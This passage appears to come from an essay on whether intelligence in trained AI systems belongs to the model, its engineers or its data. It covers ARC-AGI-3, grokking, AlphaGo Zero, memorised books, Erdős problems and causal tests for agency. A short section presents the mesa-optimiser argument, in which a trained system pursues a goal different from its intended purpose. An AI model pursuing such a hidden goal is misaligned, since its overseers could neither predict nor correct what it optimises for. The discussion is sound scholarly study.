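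What counts as the learner depends on when we say the learning began. If it began before training, the learner is the training procedure, which had few priors and needed an enormous amount of experience. If it began with the first move of the game, the learner is the finished model, which had many priors and needed little experience. At maximum effort on the Provider Adapter harness, Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels.

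That result shows that Astra needs little experience of a new game, but not how much relevant knowledge it already had. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, and says that a test built on basic human knowledge isn't suitable for machines that start with more. The games are meant to require only that basic knowledge, but a model trained on thousands of similar puzzles might still have an advantage. So Astra's efficiency is strong evidence that it can learn new games, but weaker evidence that it learns more intelligently than people do.

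Dretske's requirement that intelligence come from learning had a similar problem with time, since a system could keep a skill long after learning it. Chollet at least asks about something the system can still do. A tester who doesn't know the system's history can check for it by giving the system a new game.

### Trying, failing and revising

Kasparov conceded that Deep Blue was intelligent in its results but not in its process. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, try to say what an intelligent process must include. They argue that intelligence is the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of that activity.

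The paper lists seven features of how a person works on a problem: the person makes and revises attempts, returns to the problem over time, tolerates uncertainty, responds to the material, judges which problems are worth solving, answers to other people and is changed by the practice. Two systems are "weakly equivalent" if they produce the same outputs, and "strongly equivalent" if they also share these seven features. Strongly equivalent systems needn't follow the same steps or be made of the same materials. For example, a honeybee swarm choosing a nest site goes through a version of the process, since scouts explore rival sites and the swarm commits itself only as evidence accumulates.

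Their main example of weak equivalence is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained further on more than ten million choices by people in psychology experiments. It predicts what people will choose, even in some experiments outside its training data. But it often still predicts their choices without the instructions or with misleading ones. A person who couldn't read the instructions wouldn't know what to do, so Centaur probably isn't reaching its answers the way people do.

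Richardson and colleagues think that agentic systems, which plan and use tools over many steps, carry out some of the seven features and only display others. A system that changes its plan when a tool returns an unexpected result really responds to its material. Written reasoning may be only a display, because it often doesn't match the computation that produced the answer. But in OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse when the harness discarded its reasoning and older moves, and OpenAI found that keeping the reasoning made the model better at learning over time. The reasoning was therefore probably more than a display, even if it didn't mean what it appeared to mean.

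In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat, and then modelled the moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is close to the cycle of trial and revision that Richardson and colleagues describe, and nobody had planned the revisions for Astra.

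Their account and Chollet's can disagree about the same piece of work. Suppose two students with the same background find a proof, the first after ten failed attempts and the second after one. Chollet would normally call the second student more intelligent, because she needed less experience. If intelligence consists in attempting and revising, the first student has done more of it. But her failures are valuable only if she learned from them, and she might have learned nothing if she tried ten ideas at random. The process account therefore needs a measure of how well a system uses its failures, which is roughly what Chollet's formula is meant to provide.

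Richardson and colleagues also say that no agentic system frames the problem it is solving. In ARC-AGI-3 the player has to discover the goal, but somebody else chose it, so Astra's success doesn't refute them. It is less clear why this should make the solution any less Astra's. A student who proves a theorem for homework without help didn't choose the theorem, but the proof is still hers.

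## What engineers specify and what training adds

OpenAI's engineers made many decisions before Astra played ARC-AGI-3, but nobody there chose its moves. The makers of a neural network choose its architecture, meaning how many weights it has and how its parts connect. They choose the training measure, usually a formula called the loss, which gives a low number for good outputs and a high number for bad ones. They choose the data, or a game or other task that will generate data. They also decide how much computation to use, and smaller matters such as how far each training step may move the weights.

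Engineers don't write the weights, which start as random numbers and change during training, or the steps the finished network takes to reach an answer. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic explains that its model Claude isn't programmed directly but learns its own strategies during training, and that these "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

### One weight update

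Suppose a network multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the inputs are 2 and −1 and the weights are 3 and 1, the output is (2 × 3) + (−1 × 1) = 5. If the right answer is 9 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is (5 − 9)² = 16.

The training procedure now works out how fast the loss would change if each weight rose a little. For this network, the rate is 2 × error × input. For the first weight that gives 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16, so raising the weight would lower the loss. For the second it gives 2 × (−4) × (−1) = 8, so raising the weight would increase the loss. The procedure moves each weight in the helpful direction by a small fraction of its rate, here one hundredth:

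first weight: 3 − 0.01 × (−16) = 3.16

second weight: 1 − 0.01 × 8 = 0.92

The output is now 5.4 and the loss is 12.96. This method is called gradient descent. In a large network, the effect of one weight depends on many others, but a computer can still calculate the rate at which the loss changes with each weight and repeat the update as many times as the engineers' computing budget allows.

An engineer could do this update by hand, and she would know that 3 became 3.16 because the change reduced the error on one example. She wouldn't know what role the weight would play in the network after a million more updates. In Samuel's draughts program, each weight belonged to a feature that he had described, but nobody describes what the weights in a neural network are for, and training has to produce the features as well.

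### A network that adds by going round a circle

After training, researchers can sometimes find out what the weights do. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on addition modulo 113, which works like telling time on a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112. Fifty hours after 100 o'clock, it is 37 o'clock, because 100 + 50 − 113 = 37.

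The network was a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, but it had only one layer. It represented each number by 128 values. Four "attention heads" combined information about the two numbers, and 512 artificial neurons processed it further. In total, the network had about 226,000 weights. For each pair of numbers, it scored all 113 possible answers, and its output was the answer with the highest score. The researchers didn't program it with a method for adding. Each number reached the network as one of 113 unrelated symbols, so it wasn't given even the fact that 5 comes after 4.

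There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network trained on a random 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and went through these 40,000 times. After roughly 1,400 rounds it had memorised the answers to its training pairs but did badly on all the others, so it was not much more than a lookup table. After about 10,000 rounds its accuracy on the pairs it had never seen climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of late improvement "grokking".

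A lookup table has no entry for a pair that nobody put in it, so the network must have been doing something else by then. Nanda and his colleagues found the following method in its weights:

1. Put each number on a circle with 113 equally spaced points. The number 100 is then at an angle of 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. The network holds the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself.
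2. Add the angles. The sum is 477.9 degrees, or 117.9 after a full turn. The network gets the sine and cosine of the sum from two rules found in any trigonometry textbook: cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. Compare the result with every possible answer. If an answer is at angle z, its score is cos(x + y − z), which reaches its maximum of 1 when the angles match. The number 37 is at 117.9 degrees, so it wins.

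The circle takes care of the subtraction of 113, because a full turn changes nothing.

With one circle, the right answer would outscore the others only narrowly, since 36 and 38 would both score 0.998. The network therefore used five circles with different spacings. On one of them, each number is 14/113 of a turn beyond the number before it, and on another it is 35/113. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the first of these circles but −0.990 on the second. Those scores add up to about 0.01, while the right answer gets 2.

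### Whether the network really uses this method

A long enough search through 226,000 numbers may turn up a pattern that plays no part in the network's answers, so Nanda and his colleagues checked their finding in several ways. Activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed, and a formula built from the five circles alone accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's final scores. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas of the kind the method requires, the loss rose by 3 per cent and accuracy didn't change.

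The most convincing check was to remove parts of the computation. When the researchers removed the five circles' waves from the network's scores, its performance fell to chance. When they removed everything except these waves, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the network did slightly better than before. If the waves had been a by-product of some other method, removing them should have done little harm, and removing everything else should have ruined the network's performance.

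The researchers trained four more networks that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine where the weights start. All four used the same method, but with three or four circles instead of five and different spacings. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. No decision by the researchers explains why one network got the first set and another the second.

The method itself depended less on chance. It appeared with every seed, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric rules in an image-generating network that did sums with pictures. So the task seems to make this solution more likely, although the choice of training settings matters too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different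 settings led to quite different mechanisms.

Mathematicians have known the two rules for centuries. Nanda's team knew them too but didn't put them into the network, whose data consisted only of pairs and answers. The team had to discover the method by analyzing the trained network, which they say took a great deal of manual effort. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the method clever. If it is, nobody had the clever idea of using it here. The network is hardly intelligent, since it can't even multiply, but it adds competently using steps that no one wrote.

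### Addition in a language model

Such a small network might be a special case. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) looked for a similar method in three large language models, which had learned arithmetic as part of their general training. These models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve shaped like the thread of a screw. A position on a helix can record both where a number falls in a cycle and how large it is. In one model, layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that into an answer. The researchers located these steps by copying internal activity from one calculation into another and seeing which changes affected the answer most.

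Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. According to a review of the paper, part of how the model adds works like a small lookup table. One internal feature becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely. A child working out 36 + 59 also uses a memorised fact, 6 + 9 = 15. So a model can store some pieces of an answer and work out the rest.

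A language model's training data presumably include many arithmetic lessons written by people, and models may have learned the right answers from them. But they can't have learned this way of reaching the answers there, because the lessons teach pupils to write the numbers in columns and carry the one, not to put numbers on a helix.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

It is hard to know how much of a language model's ability comes from the people whose writing it learned from, because nobody can train one without any writing. In Go, DeepMind could train programs both with and without human games. According to Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*, AlphaGo first learned to imitate 100,000 games by strong amateurs, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in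 2017, learned without any human games.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain how AlphaGo Zero learned. For any position, its network gives a probability for each move and estimates the outcome for the player to move, from −1 for certain defeat to +1 for certain victory. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore 1,600 lines of play, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to the search's choice and the game's result. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the estimate adds (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. As the network improves, so does the search, which then gives the network better moves to imitate.

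The two programs then played a match under the conditions Lee Sedol had faced.

| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Human games used in training | Yes | None |
| Training time | Several months | 3 days, with 4.9 million games against itself |
| Specialised chips used in the match | 48 | 4 |
| Games won | 0 | 100 |

A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. It then won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a program of much the same design that had also learned from human games.

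AlphaGo Zero also had a better architecture, so the 100–0 result doesn't by itself show that human games were a hindrance. Silver and his colleagues made a fairer comparison by training the same architecture on human games alone. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught player surpassed it in playing strength within 24 hours.

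Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that DeepMind exaggerated when it said that AlphaGo Zero started from a blank slate. Silver and colleagues list what they gave it: the rules, a way to score finished games, a network shaped to fit a 19 by 19 grid, and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference. They also wrote the search program, which made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. The large version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning three games in four. In another test, two changes to the architecture each added about 600 points.

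Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* quotes David Silver, who led the project, as saying that algorithms matter "much more" than huge amounts of data and computation.

But somebody who knew everything on the engineers' list about Go would still be a beginner. The engineers gave AlphaGo Zero nothing like Deep Blue's thousands of chess patterns. In training, it found several of the corner sequences that professionals play, and later replaced some of them with variations that professionals didn't know. A ladder, a chain of captures that can run across the whole board, is among the first things a human player learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned it late. The engineers' claim to the program's skill rests on having designed a very good way of learning Go. Human players have a claim to some of the original AlphaGo's skill, but hardly any to AlphaGo Zero's.

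### The people who wrote the data

A language model is much more like the original AlphaGo, and it learns from far more varied human examples. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) describe such models as a new way for people to use information that other people have gathered, as they already do with writing, print and internet search. They argue that the models are not intelligent agents at all.

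Farrell and his colleagues think the algorithms that extract patterns from human text are fairly simple, and that the models' success depends mainly on libraries, the web, the tens of thousands of people who rate their outputs, and the users who work out what to ask. Someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is "really engaging in a technically mediated relationship" with thousands of earlier applicants. Intelligent agents, in contrast, act on a changing world, revise their picture of it as evidence arrives, and set themselves new goals. Farrell and his colleagues accept that a machine might do this one day, but say that making large models larger won't achieve it. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on the article, calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

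If a chatbot suggests opening a cover letter with a particular achievement, it probably does so because many applicants and careers advisers worked out that this was a good idea, though they get no credit for it.

It is less clear that this makes the competence theirs. The algorithm's simplicity doesn't show that it does, because a simple rule can produce something that is in neither the rule nor the data. Nanda's network learned from 3,830 correct sums by the same kind of weight update as the tiny network above, and neither the sums nor the update contains a circle. Farrell and his colleagues also compare large models to markets, in which a price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know. They write that such summaries "both depend on and go beyond" the knowledge of individual people. A trader can contribute to the price of copper without knowing what it should be. Similarly, everything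 a model learns could come from the people who wrote its training text, and the model could still do things that none of them can.

### Memorised text

Writers' claim to a model's intelligence is strongest when the model repeats what they wrote. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers recovered two whole books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that recites *1984* is plainly echoing, in Block's sense, the intelligence of George Orwell, who devised the plot.

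These two books were extreme cases. In most of the experiments, the researchers extracted part of the first chapter, and then the text often departed from the original. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) compared 14 models on 200 books and found that memorisation varied widely. Two of Meta's large Llama models appeared to have memorised most of several books and all of a few. Models that had memorised little else could still repeat certain passages, perhaps because people had quoted those passages so often. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found a good deal of *The Great Gatsby* in the models it tested but very little of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*.

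It also found that larger models generally memorised more. There is no method for working out the text of *1984*, so a large model that predicts such text well has to store it. Memorising is therefore not always a temporary stage in training, though it was for Nanda's network, which dropped its memorised answers once it had a better method.

These experiments show only the minimum that a model has memorised. It may have memorised passages that nobody has extracted, and it may remember an idea without the words. If it gives an unusual argument in new sentences, a search for matching text won't show that a philosopher published the argument in 1974. A question that nobody has answered is a better test. Nanda's network answered all its training pairs correctly both when it had only memorised them and after it had learned the method, so only pairs outside the training set could distinguish the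 two.

### Problems without a known answer

Mathematics has many such questions. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test of 68 problems that Bloom chose for interest and difficulty from the 652 still open. A system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

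Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results on 68 problems. Each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved problem 74 by finding a counterexample, which took 15 hours and cost $218. It proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247.

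In less systematic runs with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. Luck may have played a part in those, since it solved two of them in only one attempt out of three. But it solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four, so it seems able to solve those two reliably. It made 172 attempts at the other problems and solved none of them. Computing for the five solutions cost more than $220,000.

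The score was soon out of date as a measure of what AI could do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

As far as Bloom and Epoch AI knew, no one had solved any of these problems in August 2026, so Astra wasn't repeating a solution. They could have missed one, though. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), the OpenAI vice-president Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had actually found solutions in published papers that Bloom hadn't come across. Finding them was useful, but the intelligence in those solutions belonged to the people who wrote the papers.

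Even a new proof may owe a great deal to the data. Astra had presumably learned from a large part of the mathematical literature, and during the test it could also consult an offline library of 476,000 papers. If it combined a lemma from one paper with a construction from another, both papers contributed to the proof. Most proofs by human mathematicians draw on earlier work in the same way, and we don't say that they really belong to the mathematicians they cite. Those mathematicians supplied the pieces, but none of them had seen how to combine them to solve this problem.

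Lean's part in the result is harder to assess. Farrell and his colleagues say that large models have no conception of truth and falsity and simply generate text. Astra could test its attempts in Lean, a proof checker that people had built, and try again. The ability to produce correct proofs may therefore belong to Astra and Lean together. But Lean only accepts or rejects attempts, and doesn't suggest which counterexample to try.

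SiliconANGLE points out that even after Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. The score and the proofs are evidence against the claim that a language model can only pass on answers that people have already found, but they don't show whether Astra understands what it proved.

### Choosing the data and the measure

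The engineers' supporters also reply that engineers design the result by choosing the data and the measure of success, because these choices determine what training produces.

Nanda's network provides good evidence for this. The researchers chose to train it with weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight a little at each update unless the data counteract this. Memorising the pairs took larger weights than the method with circles did, so weight decay gradually favoured the method with circles. Without weight decay or something similar, the network memorised its training pairs and never learned to add the others.

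People can set a standard without knowing how to meet it. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea to within half a degree. The prize was a large part of why John Harrison spent decades building clocks that could do it. Parliament deserves credit for choosing the problem and the measure of success, but the knowledge of how to build the clocks was Harrison's.

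The comparison is imperfect because Harrison devised his clocks by thinking, whereas gradient descent doesn't think. It shows only that the engineers didn't work out the network's method by choosing the measure, not that somebody else must have worked it out.

The engineers' share of the design depends on what they knew when they made their choices. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes a later experiment on addition modulo 113. The researchers already knew about the circles, and they changed the architecture to remove some of the freedom that lets a network memorise, expecting the network to reach the trigonometric method sooner. They still didn't write the weights, but they knew the method and arranged for training to find it, so they have a claim to its working steps that Nanda's team did not have.

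Engineers can also supply the working steps through the data they choose. If they wrote out thousands of sums with the sines and cosines at every stage, and trained a network to reproduce each line, training would only copy their steps into the weights. A language model's data contain some material like this, such as worked solutions in textbooks, alongside questions with only an answer and questions with none. The engineers selected this material, but other people wrote most of it. If a model learns to solve quadratic equations by following the steps in a textbook, the textbook's author has a better claim to those steps than the engineer who added the book to the training data.

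## Causal tests for where the agent is

The engineers who trained DQN to play Atari games chose the score as its reward, and training produced a network that scores well. This doesn't settle whether the network moves the bat in order to score or only makes movements that training selected because they scored. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a kind of experiment for such questions. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions "influenced the world in a different way".

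"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow as well as any plug could, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Both may produce the best possible result, but only the firm acts as it does because of that result.

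### A mouse on the ice

Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

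If it sets off to the left, its chance is 0.30, so it should go right.

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. The graph would look the same for a clockwork toy that always went right. Watching them wouldn't distinguish the mouse from the toy either, as long as the cheese was usually on the right.

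Kenton and colleagues therefore give each of these three variables a second variable, called its mechanism, that specifies how the original depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the 0.75, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the 0.9, and the mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy. An experimenter can then change one mechanism and see whether the policy changes too.

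If she lowers the chance that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, setting off to the right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. A mouse that knows about the change will go left, while the toy will still go right. She could also leave that chance at 0.9 and make the ice so slippery that the mouse reaches the side it set off for only a quarter of the time. The mouse should then set off to the left in order to slip to the right.

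The mouse needs a chance to learn about the change. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese and runs only one trial, even a clever mouse will go the wrong way. So she repeats the trial under the new conditions until the mouse's behaviour settles.

She can also find out what the mouse is after. If she hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has any reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. Another check excludes things that change for no purpose. The smell in the right-hand square changes when she moves the cheese and would do so even if the smell affected nothing, whereas the mouse's policy wouldn't respond to the cheese if its choices had no effect.

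Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents and their ends correctly under certain assumptions. They also describe a case in which it fails, where a person and a robot share exactly the same aim and the robot has to learn that aim by watching the person. The method treats all their decisions as those of a single agent. This is a problem for deciding whether a machine or its engineer is the agent, because engineers usually try to give machines their own aims.

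### When the action stops working

One can try the same intervention on many devices by arranging for an action to stop bringing the result it was meant to bring.

| Device | What has changed | What the device does on its own | What happens if one includes more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm clock | Its owner has gone deaf | Rings as before | The owner buys one that shakes the pillow |
| Mousetrap | The mice are strong enough to pull free | Snaps as before | The owner fits a stronger spring |
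| Search program for noughts and crosses | Three in a row now loses | Changes its moves if the rules are among its inputs, but otherwise still plays for lines | A programmer swaps the scores for winning and losing |
| Trained network with fixed weights and no memory | Someone has swapped the left and right controls | Gives the same output for the same screen | Retraining reverses its moves |
| Trained network with fixed weights and a record of its earlier moves | Someone has swapped the left and right controls | May work out what has happened and switch | Retraining may help it to do so sooner |

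Considered on their own, the alarm clock and the mousetrap fail the test, as Gell's arrow trap would. The fixed network without a memory also fails. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned from reward is generally not an agent after training ends, because it can no longer adapt if the effects of its actions change.

But a system with fixed weights can still change how it acts. Astra's weights stayed the same while it learned what the controls did in an unfamiliar game. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that people can teach a language model some things in the prompt, the text they give it to respond to.

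The search program is harder to classify than the table suggests. If it takes the rules as an input, one could say that it adapts its policy when they change, or that it always follows the same policy of reading the rules and searching for the best move. Which description fits depends on whether the rules count as a mechanism or as part of the situation the program responds to. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, note that the 2022 method leaves this choice to whoever draws the graph.

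### Including the maker

Kenton and colleagues say that whether a simple device counts as an agent depends on whether one includes the process that created it. A thermostat would not adapt if someone made its heater cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, and they count a training process as one even when the network it produces is not. They find this dependence inconvenient but think it reflects an important fact, that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

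It matters how the creation process adapts, though. To improve a mousetrap, somebody has to notice that the mice are escaping and think of a stronger spring. If someone swaps the controls of DQN's game, the engineers can retrain the network successfully without knowing about the swap.

The result also depends on how much time the system has to adapt. MENACE can adapt to a new rule over many games, but not during a single one. MacDermott and colleagues use Daniel Dennett's distinction between systems that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. For example, a species may take many generations to adapt to cold by growing thicker fur, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat.

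Leaving something out of the graph can make the method label the wrong thing as the decision. In another example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, somebody builds it, and its readings are right or wrong. If the graph contains all three, the method labels the blueprint as the decision, because the designer would have drawn a different one for a different temperature scale. If the graph omits the blueprint, the method labels the thermometer instead. Kenton and colleagues find this reasonable, since somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer, but the thermometer clearly didn't make that decision. So when the method labels a network's output as a decision, one should check whether something missing from the graph made the choice.

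Which agents the method finds also depends on how detailed the causal graph is. Some learning systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor follows the critic's predictions, and training makes those predictions more accurate. In a detailed graph, the method finds two agents, neither of which has the reward as its end. In a simpler graph without the critic, it finds one agent whose end is the reward. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, argue that the simpler graph is legitimate if it faithfully captures what happens in the detailed one. If so, a whole system can pursue an end that none of its parts pursues.

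### The bottle cap

The examples so far treat a device's failure to adapt as evidence that it isn't pursuing an end, but whether it has failed depends on whose end is meant. If the rules of a game change so that three in a row loses, a search program that keeps playing for three in a row fails by its owner's standard but does as well as ever by the one written into it, which still gives three in a row the highest score.

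*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what people or training have optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. The paper illustrates this with a bottle cap, an example the AI researcher Daniel Filan had used in 2018. The cap keeps water in the bottle very well because a person looked for a design that would work, but the cap itself doesn't look for ways to keep the water in.

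Filan criticised definitions on which a system optimises for a goal if the goal is achieved more fully than it would be if the system didn't exist or were randomly scrambled. By that standard, a bottle cap optimises for keeping water in the bottle. Filan objected that his liver would also optimise for his bank balance, because he would earn much less without it.

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan says that such definitions can also miss real optimisers. Suppose a second chess program is ready to take over whenever the first stops working. Removing the first program would make no difference to the result, even though the first program searches for good moves in every game.

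The causal test of Kenton and colleagues handles both cases better. The cap would stay the same if the neck of the bottle were wider, while the chess program would change its moves if it learned of a new rule. But this test has a problem too. Suppose an engineer installs a guard that would force the program to play its usual moves if it tried to change them. Until someone changes the rules, the guard does nothing and the program searches as before. Yet the program would now fail the test. The experimenter could switch off the guard first, but then she has already decided that the guard isn't part of the agent.

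Hubinger and colleagues avoid this problem by looking inside the system. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through options, such as actions or plans, for ones that score well by a standard represented within it. On this definition, Lomont's search program is an optimiser and Munroe's map isn't. A network that recognises pandas has a purpose, but it generally doesn't search for anything.

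A network could learn to search, however. Hubinger and colleagues would then call the training procedure the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser. The two can have different goals. In their example, engineers reward a system for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. A system that searches for doors and one that searches for red things would do equally well in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the first would go to a door and the second to a red object.

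The engineers' choice of mazes would have given the system the goal of reaching red things, even if none of the engineers had ever thought of that goal. They would have a claim to the system's purpose but little claim to its goal.

Hubinger and colleagues raised this as a possibility and did not demonstrate it experimentally. Their example of a network that plans, TreeQN, plans because people designed it to, although other researchers had shown that networks could learn optimisation procedures. Hubinger and colleagues also admit that they don't know whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent goal.

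### Relative to what?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no one can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame. Choosing a frame means deciding where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting.

It can be difficult to decide where an agent ends, whether it has a goal and whether it adapts. A blind man's stick might be part of him or part of his surroundings. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has that as its goal, and that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. A policy that always gives the same response to the same input might count as adaptive because its output changes with the input, or as fixed because the rule linking them stays the same. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether something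 is an agent depends on "arbitrary commitments". Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

Kenton and colleagues had already accepted that their labels depend on which variables one includes. But a relative answer can still be definite. A seated passenger on a train may be at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both statements are true, and any other speed given relative to the seat or the track would be wrong.

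Similarly, someone might ask whether a network changes its moves, without retraining, within fifty turns after somebody swaps the controls. That question specifies a boundary, a change and a period, and anyone who runs the experiment should get the same answer. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) also treats agenthood as relative to a level of description and a time horizon, but denies that this makes it "an arbitrary observer effect". *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) lets an observer decide where to divide the agent from its environment, then uses interventions to measure how each affects the other.

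"Arbitrary" is also too strong for the choice of goals. Jørgensen and colleagues agree that anything counts as an agent if one gives it a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well, but they point out that such a goal is useless for prediction. They call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in some circumstances. The rock's supposed goal doesn't help predict what it will do if a ditch would take it down faster, because the rock will go wherever gravity and the slope take it.

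The reason for asking can also determine which frame to use. Someone who wants to know what DQN can do now should test the finished network over the period in which people will use it. Someone who wants to know where its aims came from should also include its training and the people who set that up. The first person may find no agent in the network alone while the second finds one in the larger process, but they don't disagree, because they asked about different systems.

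### Agency and intelligence

Abel and colleagues say that the relationship between intelligence and agency is "not yet well understood", but a test for one isn't a test for the other. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one of which gives it a reward. It presses the same button again after a reward and changes buttons after a failure. If someone moves the reward to the other button, the machine changes its behaviour after one mistake, because what it does depends on the results of its actions. A child could build this machine from a few switches, yet it passes the causal test.

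A system can also be competent without being an agent, and AlexNet is an example. Deep Blue would have failed the test if someone had changed the rules of chess without reprogramming it, but that failure wouldn't have made its play against Kasparov any worse.

The causal test can miss an agent that isn't clever enough to adapt its behavior. Kenton and colleagues prove their result for agents that always find the best response. Suppose a beginner at chess hears that stalemate now counts as a win. She wants to win and understands the new rule but can't see how to force a stalemate, so she plays the same moves as before. An experimenter who looks only for a change in her moves will conclude that she isn't trying to win.

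MacDermott and colleagues designed their 2024 measure partly to avoid this problem. It asks how much better one can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a goal, with whatever degree of competence fits best, than by treating all its actions as equally likely. In a version of the mouse example without ice, a mouse that can see the cheese goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Using natural logarithms, its score is

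(0.8 × ln 0.8) + (0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, one that moves at random scores 0, and one that usually goes towards the cheese scores in between. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure shows only that the mouse's behaviour is unlikely to be an accident.

A high score doesn't show intelligence either. A toy mouse with a magnet in its nose would score 0.69 if someone hid a piece of iron in the cheese. On ice where it nearly always slipped the opposite way, the toy would keep heading for the cheese and missing, while a real mouse might learn to set off away from the cheese so that it slipped toward it.

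Adapting to one change is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, since a designer could prepare the toy for the slippery ice by adding a switch that reverses its wheels. Adapting to many changes that nobody prepared the toy for would be stronger evidence, for the reasons Chollet gives. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that a system that chooses well over a wide range of circumstances can't rely on stored actions, and must have a model of the world and use it as it acts.

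## Credit and blame

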